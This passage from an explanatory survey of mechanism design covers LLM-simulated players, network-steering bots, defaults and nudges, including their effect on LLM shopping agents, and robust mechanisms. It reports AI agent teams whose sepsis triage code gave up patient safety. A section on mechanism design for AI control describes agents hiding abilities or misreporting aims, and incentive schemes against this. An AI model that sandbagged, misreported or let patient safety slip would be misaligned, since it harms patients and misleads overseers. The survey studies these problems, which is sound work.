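Recording enough human play is expensive, so some researchers are trying language models as substitutes. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) builds 3,691 player profiles from 366 games in which people contribute to a shared account, and uses them to simulate how people would play under new designs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a Llama 4 model reproduced how much groups of people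 cooperated but not how individuals behaved, and concludes that such simulations cannot yet replace experiments with people. A planner trained on simulated players could repeat the rational planner's mistake, which came from misjudging one player in four.

### From online games to public policy

The participants were online volunteers from Britain and the United States, who earned up to £8 for a 20- to 30-minute investment game and about £15 an hour in the common-pool study. The computer assigned endowments at random, so rich players had not worked for their extra coins. They also could not hide coins or move to another group. Taxpayers can hide money or move elsewhere, and they may feel more entitled to what they have. How much redistribution rich players accepted in the game is therefore a poor guide to what a country's high earners would accept.

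Group size also matters, because each contribution makes a visible difference in a group of four, whereas one person's taxes have almost no effect on a national budget. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* argues that when an experiment uses low stakes and small groups, researchers should expect the real-world effect to have the same direction but not the same size. In some populations, even the direction may not hold. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, behaviour in anonymous games has corresponded poorly to everyday cooperation in small-scale societies, although researchers have reported a link in large industrial societies.

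The direction of an effect can also change within a single game. Democratic AI's planner beat the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were equal but lost to it when they were very unequal, with nothing else about the game changed. A designer who tested only one set of endowments would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. A more general answer takes much more testing. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) tested 360 versions of a game on 7,100 people to find out when letting players punish each other promotes cooperation.

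The experiments are good evidence that a planner trained on imitations can find a rule that works for new people from the same population playing the same game. They can also provide ideas for policy, such as short exclusions in place of permanent ones, but a government cannot use them to decide how high to set a tax or benefit. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present Democratic AI as a research method. In the common-pool study, they suggest first looking for real settings where data already exist and experiments are safe, such as queues in an amusement park or rewards for contributing to an online community.

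## Can a group be steered without changing its payoffs?

The planners in the investment game and the common-pool game steered people by deciding how much each received. A designer can also steer people without changing any payments, by changing who meets whom, what people see before they choose, or what happens if they do nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the name "nudge" for many such measures. An ascending clock leaves payments unchanged but helps bidders see that honest bidding is in their interest. Social dilemmas are harder to solve this way, because even people who understand them perfectly gain by acting selfishly.

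### Bots that suggest links

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed groups of 16 people in networks where each person was linked to about four others. In every round, each person chose to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Defecting saved 5 cents per neighbour whatever the neighbours did, so it was the dominant strategy in any single round.

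After each round, a few people could make or break a link. In some groups, the researchers added 16 simple bots, each linked to one person. Each bot always cooperated and offered its person extra chances to change links, which the person could decline. Eight groups played 30 rounds under each condition.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
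| Changes to links at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

When the bots always cooperated but suggested no links, cooperation fell much as it did without them. Introducing people to cooperators did not help either. Shirado and Christakis think this was because it let defectors attach themselves to people they could exploit.

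People cooperated more when more of their neighbours did, and less when they had more neighbours. Dropping a defector therefore made cooperation more likely for both reasons. Cooperators also formed clusters, where they gradually came to earn more than defectors. The payoff per link never changed, but defecting led to fewer profitable links later.

In another eight groups, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation. It helped people drop defecting neighbours, and introduced them to more cooperators only when all their neighbours were cooperating.

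### A planner that learned which links to recommend

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to recommend which links between players to make or break. This planner used the full map of links and everyone's latest choice, and players could refuse its recommendations. It learned from simulated players whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to records of real groups, so both the model of behaviour and the rule for recommending links came from data.

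The researchers then tested it on new groups of 16, who played 15 rounds with the same costs and benefits per link. On average, 69.5 per cent of people cooperated in the first round.

| Who recommended links | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, links fixed | 11 | 42.8% |
| A random rule | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| The trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

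The clustering rule followed Shirado and Christakis's approach of separating cooperators from defectors. Their bots had reversed the decline in cooperation, but in McKee and colleagues' experiment the rule only slowed it, and the planner clearly did better. The bots' final cooperation rate of 79.4 per cent doesn't show that they were better than the planner, because the two experiments differed in length and in how often people could change links.

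The planner recommended almost every possible link between two cooperators and advised breaking every link between two defectors. Early in the game, it proposed many new links between cooperators and defectors, and later it advised breaking more of them. Defectors ended up on the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

This did not punish defectors, whose average earnings never fell below those of cooperators. For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 40 cents in a round, while a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, earns 80 − 50 = 30 cents. The threat of lower earnings therefore cannot fully explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to do as others do also contributed.

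Surprisingly, the planner's early links between cooperators and defectors worked even though the bots' introductions to cooperators had failed. The planner probably succeeded because it also removed links, while the bots only added them. A defector under the planner could exploit only a few people and saw nearly everyone around them cooperating.

To check that they had understood the planner, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule based only on the two players' latest choices and the round number. For instance, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, this rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. As in the common-pool game, people could write the learned policy in a simpler form.

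The planner's networks were also unusually dense, but density alone does not seem to explain its success. Cooperation fell when the researchers created about as many links without regard to people's choices, and it fell even faster when they created as many links as possible.

### Defaults in a common-pool game

A default is what happens if a person does not choose anything else. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested defaults with groups of four people who each took between 1 and 30 tokens from a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The pool refilled after every round. A person who took *x* tokens when the group took *X* in total earned

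$$x\,(2.3-0.025X)$$

If all four people take 11 tokens, each earns 13.2, close to the most the group can achieve. But if the other three take 11, a person who takes 30 earns 21.75. In the Nash equilibrium, each takes about 18 and earns 9. If everybody takes 23, they all earn nothing.

In the first five rounds, some groups saw 11 already filled in as their choice, others saw 23, and others had to pick a number themselves. Anyone could replace the default by choosing from a menu. In the last five rounds, everyone had to pick. The table shows the average number of tokens each person took.

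| Default in rounds 1–5 | Groups | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 39 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| None | 25 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| 23 | 39 | 18.8 | 16.9 |

The default of 11 made a clear difference for only two or three rounds. The effect of the default of 23 lasted until the researchers removed it. The high default may have lasted longer because it moved people from about 16 tokens towards the equilibrium of 18, while the low default moved them away from it. Montero-Porras and colleagues add that restraint wears off because many people cooperate only if others do, and even then not fully.

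The researchers first measured how much each person cared about others' earnings. The low default temporarily restrained the more selfish people, while the high default led the more cooperative ones to take more. A badly chosen default can therefore worsen the behaviour of people who would have cooperated without one.

The effects of defaults may last longer when people choose only once. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite 2021 research by Liebe and others, which found that making green electricity the default contract had large and persistent effects. A customer who does nothing keeps that contract, whereas the people in the game had to decide again every round. The wider evidence on nudges is disputed. A large 2022 meta-analysis found that defaults and similar measures often worked better than other nudges, but a reanalysis that corrected for unpublished results found no evidence that nudges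 worked overall.

AI agents readily accept defaults. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 agents built on six recent models choose between pairs of groceries in a simulated online shop. When the shop had preselected a product, agents kept it about 92 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 86 per cent with it set high, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. More reasoning slightly strengthened the effect of a label naming one product as the category's best for customer satisfaction, which agents followed 96 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 98 per cent with it set high. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had already found older models more sensitive than people to defaults and suggestions.

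However, the agents in the shop had little reason to resist, because their instructions gave no criteria for choosing, and a satisfaction rating is useful to a shopper with no other basis for choosing. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would accept a default that conflicts with its user's instructions.

### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

A designer can also change who is responsible for what. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

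No program could do both. The test included 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of those 28 to reach 95 per cent. Even with no false alarms, this costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

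The researchers then changed how the teams worked. This table shows their estimates of how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of the gain disappeared once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
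|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. In ordinary teams, agents tended to stay within their own tasks, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. By contrast, the manager's safety document, which set out requirements for the whole program, did not lead agents to test more, but it apparently made them more cautious in their own parts.

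Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The group chat helped somewhat with two models. Neither the lead nor the document was reliable alone, and only the two together brought teams close to single agents on every model.

In another task, teams built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The combination again worked best, though for one model it only partly closed the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in this task. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family. The agents also had no conflicting interests, so a lead never had to overrule an agent that stood to lose from the decision. Agents working for competing companies might resist being overruled.

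### Comparison with payments

Sending suggestions costs little. Making cooperation dominant in Shirado and Christakis's game with bonuses would mean paying each person slightly more than 5 cents per link in every round. For 16 people with five neighbours each, this comes to about $4 a round, or about $120 over 30 rounds. Suggestions therefore cost less than bonuses, but not necessarily less than fines. Learning what to suggest also costs money. McKee and colleagues fitted their simulated players to the behaviour of 560 people, whose payments came to roughly $6,600 at the study's average.

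In *Demand response as a common pool resource game*, Buckley and Llerena (2018) compared a nudge with a price. People chose how much electricity to use over ten periods. The best amount for the group was 15 units each. Some people saw a smiling face if they used 15 or less and a sad face if they used more. For others, the price per unit rose from 1 to 3, which in theory should have led to the same average use as the faces did. Buckley and Llerena concluded that people took the nudge into account more quickly than the price.

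An intervention that works quickly may not have a lasting effect. The defaults in the common-pool game changed behaviour only while they were in place. Similarly, two learning programs returned to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma once their planner stopped paying them. The network experiments ended while the bots and planners were still making suggestions, so they don't show whether people would have kept cooperating without those suggestions.

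Payments are also more reliable when participants work out how they are being steered. Under McKee and colleagues' planner, defectors earned at least as much as cooperators, so a selfish player who noticed this would defect. Each participant played only one game, so none could use what they had learned in another. A large enough fine would still deter a player who fully understood it. The safety lead and the safety document don't depend on the agents' ignorance either, because they openly instruct agents that share the designer's aim.

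A nudge can still work when people know about it. Shirado and Christakis's bots raised cooperation even when people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. But in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, people helped less when they knew that the network included bots. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, and then less with their next human partner. A designer can avoid this problem by using a program that recommends links but doesn't play, as McKee and colleagues did.

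### Is a nudge harder to contest than a price?

Stockholm's residents could see what the congestion charge cost them and vote on it in a referendum, but a network planner's influence is much harder to notice. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, the economist Glaeser (2006) made this objection to governments that steer people for their own good without taxes or bans. He argued that a government can abuse softer measures as well as taxes and bans, but only the latter are easy to monitor and control.

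*Paternalism and Psychology* also discusses George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue's argument that discouraging an activity in this way imposes a "psychic tax" that raises no revenue. In Buckley and Llerena's experiment, for instance, a sad face may make using electricity less pleasant, but nobody gains from that displeasure. If a government raised the price instead, it could return the money.

In online experiments that Rubinstein helped to run, many people opposed government nudges because they worried about manipulation and feared that compulsory measures would follow. People objected less when an employer did the nudging.

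Defenders of nudges reply that people remain free to refuse, which they cannot do with a tax. Glaeser himself generally agreed that soft measures do less damage than hard ones. Platforms also cannot avoid influencing people, since a site that suggests contacts has to suggest somebody. Prices can also be hard to check, as advertisers found when exchanges could raise the reserve price after seeing their bids.

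The freedom to refuse protects only people who notice that they have a choice and make the effort to use it. Disclosure can help. Halimeh and colleagues propose that websites attach machine-readable labels to defaults and popularity badges so that AI agents can discount them.

A platform that suggests links in a network has to disclose its rule as well as its suggestions. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that opaque algorithms that shape human contacts may have side effects such as polarisation, and Shirado and Christakis note that clusters of like-minded people can become echo chambers. A platform could publish a rule as simple as the one McKee and colleagues derived from their planner. A driver can compare a bill with the published charge, but a network member sees only their own suggestions and cannot tell whether the platform followed its rule. An auditor with the platform's records could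 check, because the rule gives a probability for each kind of link in each round.

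## What can a designer do when the behavioural model may be wrong?

Whether designers use payments or suggestions, they choose a rule based on how they predict participants will respond. A model fitted to past behaviour may predict well under the existing rule but fail as soon as that rule changes.

Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bids half their value in a first-price auction. The seller earns 1/3 on average. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the lower bid, the bidders switch to bidding their full values. The lower value averages 1/3, so revenue stays the same. A designer who assumes that people will go on bidding as they did in the first-price auction would wrongly expect revenue to halve, because the lower of the recorded bids averages 1/6.

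The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic forecasting in 1976. Forecasters had estimated regularities from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. But people partly base their choices on policy, so a new policy can change the regularities. The standard example is the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government could not rely on this to reduce unemployment by raising inflation, because people who came to expect the inflation would allow for it in their wages and prices. Economists still disagree about how large the resulting forecasting errors are in practice.

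In the auction, the error can lead the designer to reject a change that would raise revenue. No recorded bid exceeds 1/2, so the fitted model predicts that a reserve price of 1/2 would prevent every sale. But real bidders with values above 1/2 would raise their bids to meet the reserve, and average revenue would rise from 1/3 to 5/12.

### A planner that exploits the model's errors

Training a planner against a fitted model can magnify the effect of the model's errors. Suppose the planner may charge the winner any multiple of the winning bid, and the model assumes that bidders always bid half their value. The model then predicts that charging double the bid will earn 2/3 on average, the winner's full value for the item. It predicts 3.33 for charging ten times the bid, although nobody values the item at more than 1. Real bidders would divide their bids by the same multiple, so revenue would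 remain 1/3. The planner will choose the highest multiple it can, where the model's prediction is most wrong.

Random errors cause a similar problem, because searching more rules can raise the best predicted score without raising the real one. Suppose 100 rules would each earn 10, but the model's predictions have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rule with the highest prediction will appear to earn about 12.5. With 10,000 such rules, it will appear to earn about 13.9, but it will still earn 10.

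The designer can restrict the search to rules similar to ones people have already played under, but may then miss a much better rule. Testing the chosen rule on new people reveals the model's error, though only after the designer has paid for the test.

### Estimating values instead of habits

A bidder's habits depend on the auction rule, but what the item is worth to them usually does not. Economists therefore try to work back from bids to values, an approach called structural estimation. In a first-price auction, let *G*(*b*) be the probability that the rival bids less than *b*, and *g*(*b*) the density of the rival's bids at *b*. A bidder with value *v* gains (*v* − *b*)*G*(*b*) on average. If *b* is the best bid, a small change in it cannot help, which gives

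$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{g(b)}$$

The designer can estimate every term on the right-hand side from recorded bids. In the example, bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*) equals *b* and each value is twice the bid. The designer recovers the true values and correctly predicts expected revenue of 1/3 for the second-price auction and 5/12 with the reserve price. Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in 2000 that the designer can use this method without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of values.

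It does assume that bidders bid optimally. Suppose they always bid 85 per cent of their value whatever the rule, much as GPT-4o did in Zhu and colleagues' auctions. The formula doubles each bid, giving estimated values between 0 and 1.7. The designer then sets a reserve price of 0.85, which no bid exceeds, so the item almost never sells. A model that treated bidding as a habit would have been right in this case.

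The designer could assume only that bidders have low regret. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) cites work that uses this assumption to narrow bidders' values to a range. For example, a bidder who keeps bidding 0.30 against rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with an average regret of at most 0.01, could have a value anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74. Assuming perfect bidding would give exactly 0.60.

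### Fitting the model across many rules

A model can also learn how behaviour depends on the rule if the data cover several rules. Suppose an experimenter, who knows the bidders' values, sees them bid half their value when the winner pays the bid and a quarter when the winner pays double. A straight line through these two points predicts that they will bid 37.5 per cent of their value when the winner pays one and a half times the bid, which is fairly close to the correct figure of 33.3 per cent. But if the winner pays triple, the same line predicts bids of zero, when bidders would bid a sixth of their value.

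Data from a wider range of rules helps the behavioural model most with rules that lie between ones people have already tried. To collect it, the designer has to pay people to play under rules that may be bad for them, as in HCMD-zero. A model that works for one new rule may still fail for the next, as the virtual players' mixed record in the investment and common-pool games shows.

### Retraining after deployment

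The designer can also introduce a rule, record how people respond, refit the model and repeat, as Koster and colleagues did when they retrained their common-pool planner. This process may not settle down, because each refitted model can lead to a new rule, which changes the behaviour the model was meant to predict. Economic forecasts can also change what they predict, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast produces the outcome it predicts.

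Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that charges borrowers more if it expects them to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 70 per cent of the time when the bank forecasts 50 per cent, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The bank updates its forecast to 70 per cent, and defaults rise to 74. It updates to 74, and defaults rise to 74.8. If the bank keeps updating, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would not change it.

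A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error. If the bank forecast 83 per cent, about 77 per cent would default. The forecast would be wrong, but its average squared error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The bank would reduce its error by pushing more of its customers into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning.

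Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, β limits how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the model's error, and γ measures how sharply that error curves upwards around the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round.

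*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can converge even under stronger feedback if some part of the outcome, however small, does not depend on the model and the designer suitably limits or rescales the updates. The designer can also use two successive updates to measure how strong the feedback is. The bank's forecast rose by 20 points and then by 4, so each step is a fifth of the last. The remaining steps will add 1 point in total, so the bank can go straight to 75.

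These results require behaviour to change gradually with the rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction makes this assumption instead of modelling what participants want. But participants who respond to payoffs can change their behaviour abruptly. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, raising the fine from just below 2 to just above 2 makes cooperation a dominant strategy.

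Retraining can also leave a designer satisfied with a poor rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data produced at a stable point never contradict the model. In the first-price auction, for example, the seller's fitted model predicts that any reserve price would reduce revenue or leave it unchanged, so the seller never sets one and never sees how bidders respond to it.

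Camara and colleagues combine learning from experience with a margin of safety. In their example, a drug company designs trials to persuade a regulator, who approves a drug if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If a third of drugs are good, the company does best with a trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug then has an even chance of being good, so the regulator approves every recommended drug, or two thirds of all drugs. But if only 30 per cent of drugs are good, a recommended drug is good only 46 per cent of the time and the regulator approves nothing. If the trial instead recommends 40 per cent of the bad drugs, the regulator approves slightly fewer drugs when a third are good, 60 per cent of the total, but still approves the recommended drugs if the share of good ones falls to 30 per cent.

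The mechanism forecasts the share of good drugs from past results and builds in such a margin. In the long run, the company does about as well as with the best fixed trial, provided the regulator consistently uses what it knows. Some loss can remain if the regulator may have private information. For example, a regulator who could already tell good drugs from bad would approve only a third of the drugs, whatever the trial.

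### Rules that work whatever participants believe

The designer can instead choose a rule that relies on fewer assumptions. In 2005 Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied which outcomes a designer can achieve whatever participants believe about each other. They found that, for a broad class of problems in which participants know their own values, these are only the outcomes that some mechanism achieves with honesty as a dominant strategy. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short argument for a closely related result. A participant could be certain that the rival's value is 0.7, or any other possible value, so honesty must be best against each of them.

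Myerson's auction for two bidders with related values can fail if the designer is wrong about what the bidders believe. A bidder with the low value gains 15 if the rival's value is also low and loses 30 if it is high, so they expect to break even only if they think the rival's value is low with probability 2/3. A bidder who thinks both are equally likely expects to lose 7.5 and will stay away. The auction was meant to earn 70 on average. A second-price auction with a reserve of just under 100 earns almost 67 on average and does not depend on these beliefs, so the designer gives up only a little over 3 in expected revenue by using it.

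Gabriel Carroll applied worst-case reasoning to employment contracts in 2015. Suppose an employer knows one way a worker can do a job. This method takes effort that the worker values at 25, and it produces either 60 or 140 with equal probability. The worker may also know methods that the employer doesn't. The employer could offer a bonus of 50 for producing at least 60, or offer half of the output. With the known method, the worker earns 50 on average under either contract, or 25 after subtracting the value of the effort.

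Under the bonus, the worker might prefer an effortless method that produces exactly 60 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing. The employer would then keep only about 5 on average. Under the half share, the worker will switch only to a method that leaves them with at least 25. The worker's half of the output must therefore average at least 25, and so must the employer's. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best contract of this linear kind. However, an employer who was sure that the known method was the only one could pay the worker just over 25 and keep almost 75, instead of the 50 they would keep under the half share.

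Carroll also studied a seller of several items who knows how a buyer's value for each is distributed but not how the values are related. Selling the items separately gives the highest revenue the seller can guarantee. In the earlier two-item example, separate sales earn 0.50 however the values are related. Selling the items only as a pair, for 0.82, earns 0.54 if the values are independent but 0.48 if they are always equal.

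### Which worst case?

A designer who prepares for the worst must decide how to measure it. Hartline compares three criteria for a seller who knows only that a buyer's value lies between 1 and some upper limit. With a limit of 100, they lead to very different prices:

| Aim | Price | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of the best revenue | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed revenue | Always 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
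| Highest guaranteed share | Random, from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Smallest shortfall | Random, from 37 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 37 |

The last two columns compare the seller's average revenue with what the best price would earn if the seller knew how the buyer's value was distributed. Hartline prefers to guarantee a share of that best-price revenue, because this works equally well for small and large sales. One objection is that adding a constant to everyone's payoff changes the share but not how anyone behaves. Hartline answers that zero has a natural meaning in these problems, which is that no sale takes place.

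The designer can get a much better guarantee than 18 per cent by ruling out some cases. If *n* bidders' values come independently from the same distribution, and virtual values rise with true values, a second-price auction with no reserve earns at least a share 1 − 1/*n* of the highest possible revenue. With two bidders, the guarantee is half, but the auction actually earns 80 per cent if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

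This guarantee follows from a theorem that Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996. Under the theorem, attracting one more bidder raises revenue at least as much as setting the best reserve price. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, three bidders and no reserve bring in 1/2 on average, while two bidders and the best reserve bring in 5/12. In the proof, the seller runs the best auction for the original bidders and gives the item to the newcomer for free whenever it would go unsold. This earns the same as the best auction without the newcomer, and it always sells the item. A second-price auction with all the bidders earns the most of all auctions that always sell, so it earns at least as much.

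### The revelation gap

The revelation principle requires the designer to play the participants' equilibrium strategies for them, and those strategies depend on how values are distributed. Erika's rule of asking for 1/4 plus 2/3 of her value was right only because both values were evenly spread between 0 and 1.

A designer who does not know the distribution may therefore do better with a mechanism that lets participants use their own knowledge. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Erika or Peter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for the piano. With evenly spread values, they get 75 per cent of the possible gain, or 89 per cent of what the best mechanism without a subsidy achieves. For any independent distributions, they get at least half of what that mechanism achieves, because whoever makes the offer does at least as well as under any other mechanism, and each of them makes it half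 the time.

No mechanism based on honest reports of values guarantees any fixed share. If such a mechanism has to work for every distribution, it amounts to naming a price, perhaps at random, without knowing what the piano might be worth. Suppose Erika values it at 0.50 and Peter at 0.51. They trade only if the price falls between these figures, and the chance of that can be made as small as we like by moving their values closer together. A designer who insists on honest reports therefore loses all of the best guarantee. Hartline calls the share lost this way the revelation gap.

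The gap is smaller when a seller has seen one value drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's. Suppose that distribution has a monotone hazard rate, as uniform and normal distributions do. A seller who sets a price from the observed value can guarantee at best about 65 per cent of the highest possible revenue. The seller can instead set the price at 82.4 per cent of the observed value and ask the buyer to accept or refuse before the buyer sees that value. A buyer who knows the distribution's average accepts only if the item is worth more to them than 82.4 per cent of that average. This guarantees the seller at least 77 per cent of the highest possible revenue, even if the seller doesn't know the average.

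*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* gives a case with a similar lesson. One participant knows which of two situations is more likely and shares the designer's goal, so the designer should let that participant decide. A mechanism that collects only participants' private values cannot use this knowledge.

These mechanisms require less of the designer but more of the participants, who have to know the market and work out a good offer. Bidders in a second-price auction don't have to do either. If participants all know the distribution, the designer could in theory ask them for it and cross-check their answers. Hartline takes the success of such schemes on paper as a sign that the model's assumptions are too strong.

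### AI agents with unknown aims and abilities

The designer of an auction knows what bidders can do and roughly what they want. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI agents whose abilities and preferences the designer does not know. These agents act for the designer as well as report information. The designer can reward or forbid particular actions depending on what an agent has reported about itself.

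Such an agent can hide an ability by giving a wrong answer to a hard problem it can solve, but it cannot fake an ability because it cannot produce the right answer to a problem it can't solve. The designer therefore only has to worry about agents that understate their abilities, although any agent may misstate what it wants.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Whatever a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, the designer can also achieve by asking agents what they can do and want, then recommending actions they are able to take. Agents must have a reason both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation. The designer must check these incentives together, because an agent might gain only by misreporting and then disobeying. The proof works because a more able agent can send every message that a less able one can. If an agent gains by lying in the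 new mechanism, it could have gained just as much in the old one by sending the message of the agent it pretends to be.

### When reports help

Suppose the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent can see. The agent prefers an action that is higher than the right one by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, and its ability limits how high it can go. The designer can only set a cap on the action. If ability is no obstacle, the best cap is 1 − *b*. The agent then chooses the cap whenever the right action is above 1 − 2*b*, and the average right action in those cases is also 1 − *b*.

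Consider two equally likely agents, a weaker one that can go up to 0.8 and a stronger one that can go up to 1:

| | Best cap for the weaker agent | Best cap for the stronger agent | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker has bias 0.4, stronger 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Set each agent's best cap |
| Weaker has bias 0.1, stronger 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Set one cap of about 0.71 for both |

In the first case, the stronger agent proves its ability in order to get the looser cap, and the weaker agent cannot imitate it. The designer does as well as if it knew which agent it faced. In the second case, the stronger agent would pretend to be the weaker one to get a cap of 0.8. The designer therefore cannot give the weaker agent a looser cap, so the reports are useless and both agents get the same cap. Reports are also useless if all agents are equally able, differ only in bias, and have biases that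 are not too large, because any agent can then claim to be any other.

Whether an agent's report is useful therefore depends on whether more able agents tend to want what the designer wants, which the theory does not determine.

### What free rewards change

The designer can make a reward signal as large as it likes without using up any resources. If the designer knows that an agent's bias is *b*, and the agent loses the square of the distance from its preferred action, a charge of 2*b* per unit of action removes the bias completely, whereas a cap on the action only limits the harm the bias does.

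If the biases are unknown, two agents can sometimes correct each other. Suppose their biases are exactly opposite, such as 0.2 and −0.2, and the designer knows they are opposite but not how large they are. The designer fines both agents 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions. Each then moves towards the other, and both end up within 0.02 of the right action. A larger fine brings them closer to it. But if both agents had a bias of 0.2, they would already agree, and the fine would change nothing. Bergemann and colleagues extend the method to other known relationships between opposing biases, and leave open what to do when there is no such relationship.

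Free rewards can also make agents report honestly. Suppose that in a good situation two agents both see green, while in a bad one exactly one of them, chosen at random, sees red. The two situations are equally likely. An agent that sees green thinks the other has seen green with probability 2/3, and an agent that sees red is certain of it. The designer scores each report by how well the belief that goes with it predicts the other agent's report:

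| | Other agent reports green | Other agent reports red |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports green** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports red** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw green averages 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. An agent that saw red averages 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. In both cases, lying lowers its average score by 2/9. If an agent could gain as much as 10 elsewhere by lying, the designer can multiply the scores by more than 45, so that the loss exceeds the gain. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with such rewards, the designer can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as agents of different types hold different beliefs about each other and any agent can make any report.

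A seller could not do this with human bidders, who have limited money and can refuse to take part. The scheme also depends on knowing exactly what agents believe about each other, and robust design tries not to rely on that kind of knowledge. Bergemann and colleagues therefore present it as a benchmark.

Honesty may also be only one of several equilibria. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* shows that unlimited payments can solve this problem too, if participants' private information is independent and the designer knows how it is distributed. The added payments average zero for any participant whose rivals are honest, but rule out every equilibrium in which somebody lies. The original mechanism must give participants a strict reason to be honest, though a small adjustment can usually provide one.

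### A static model of consistent agents

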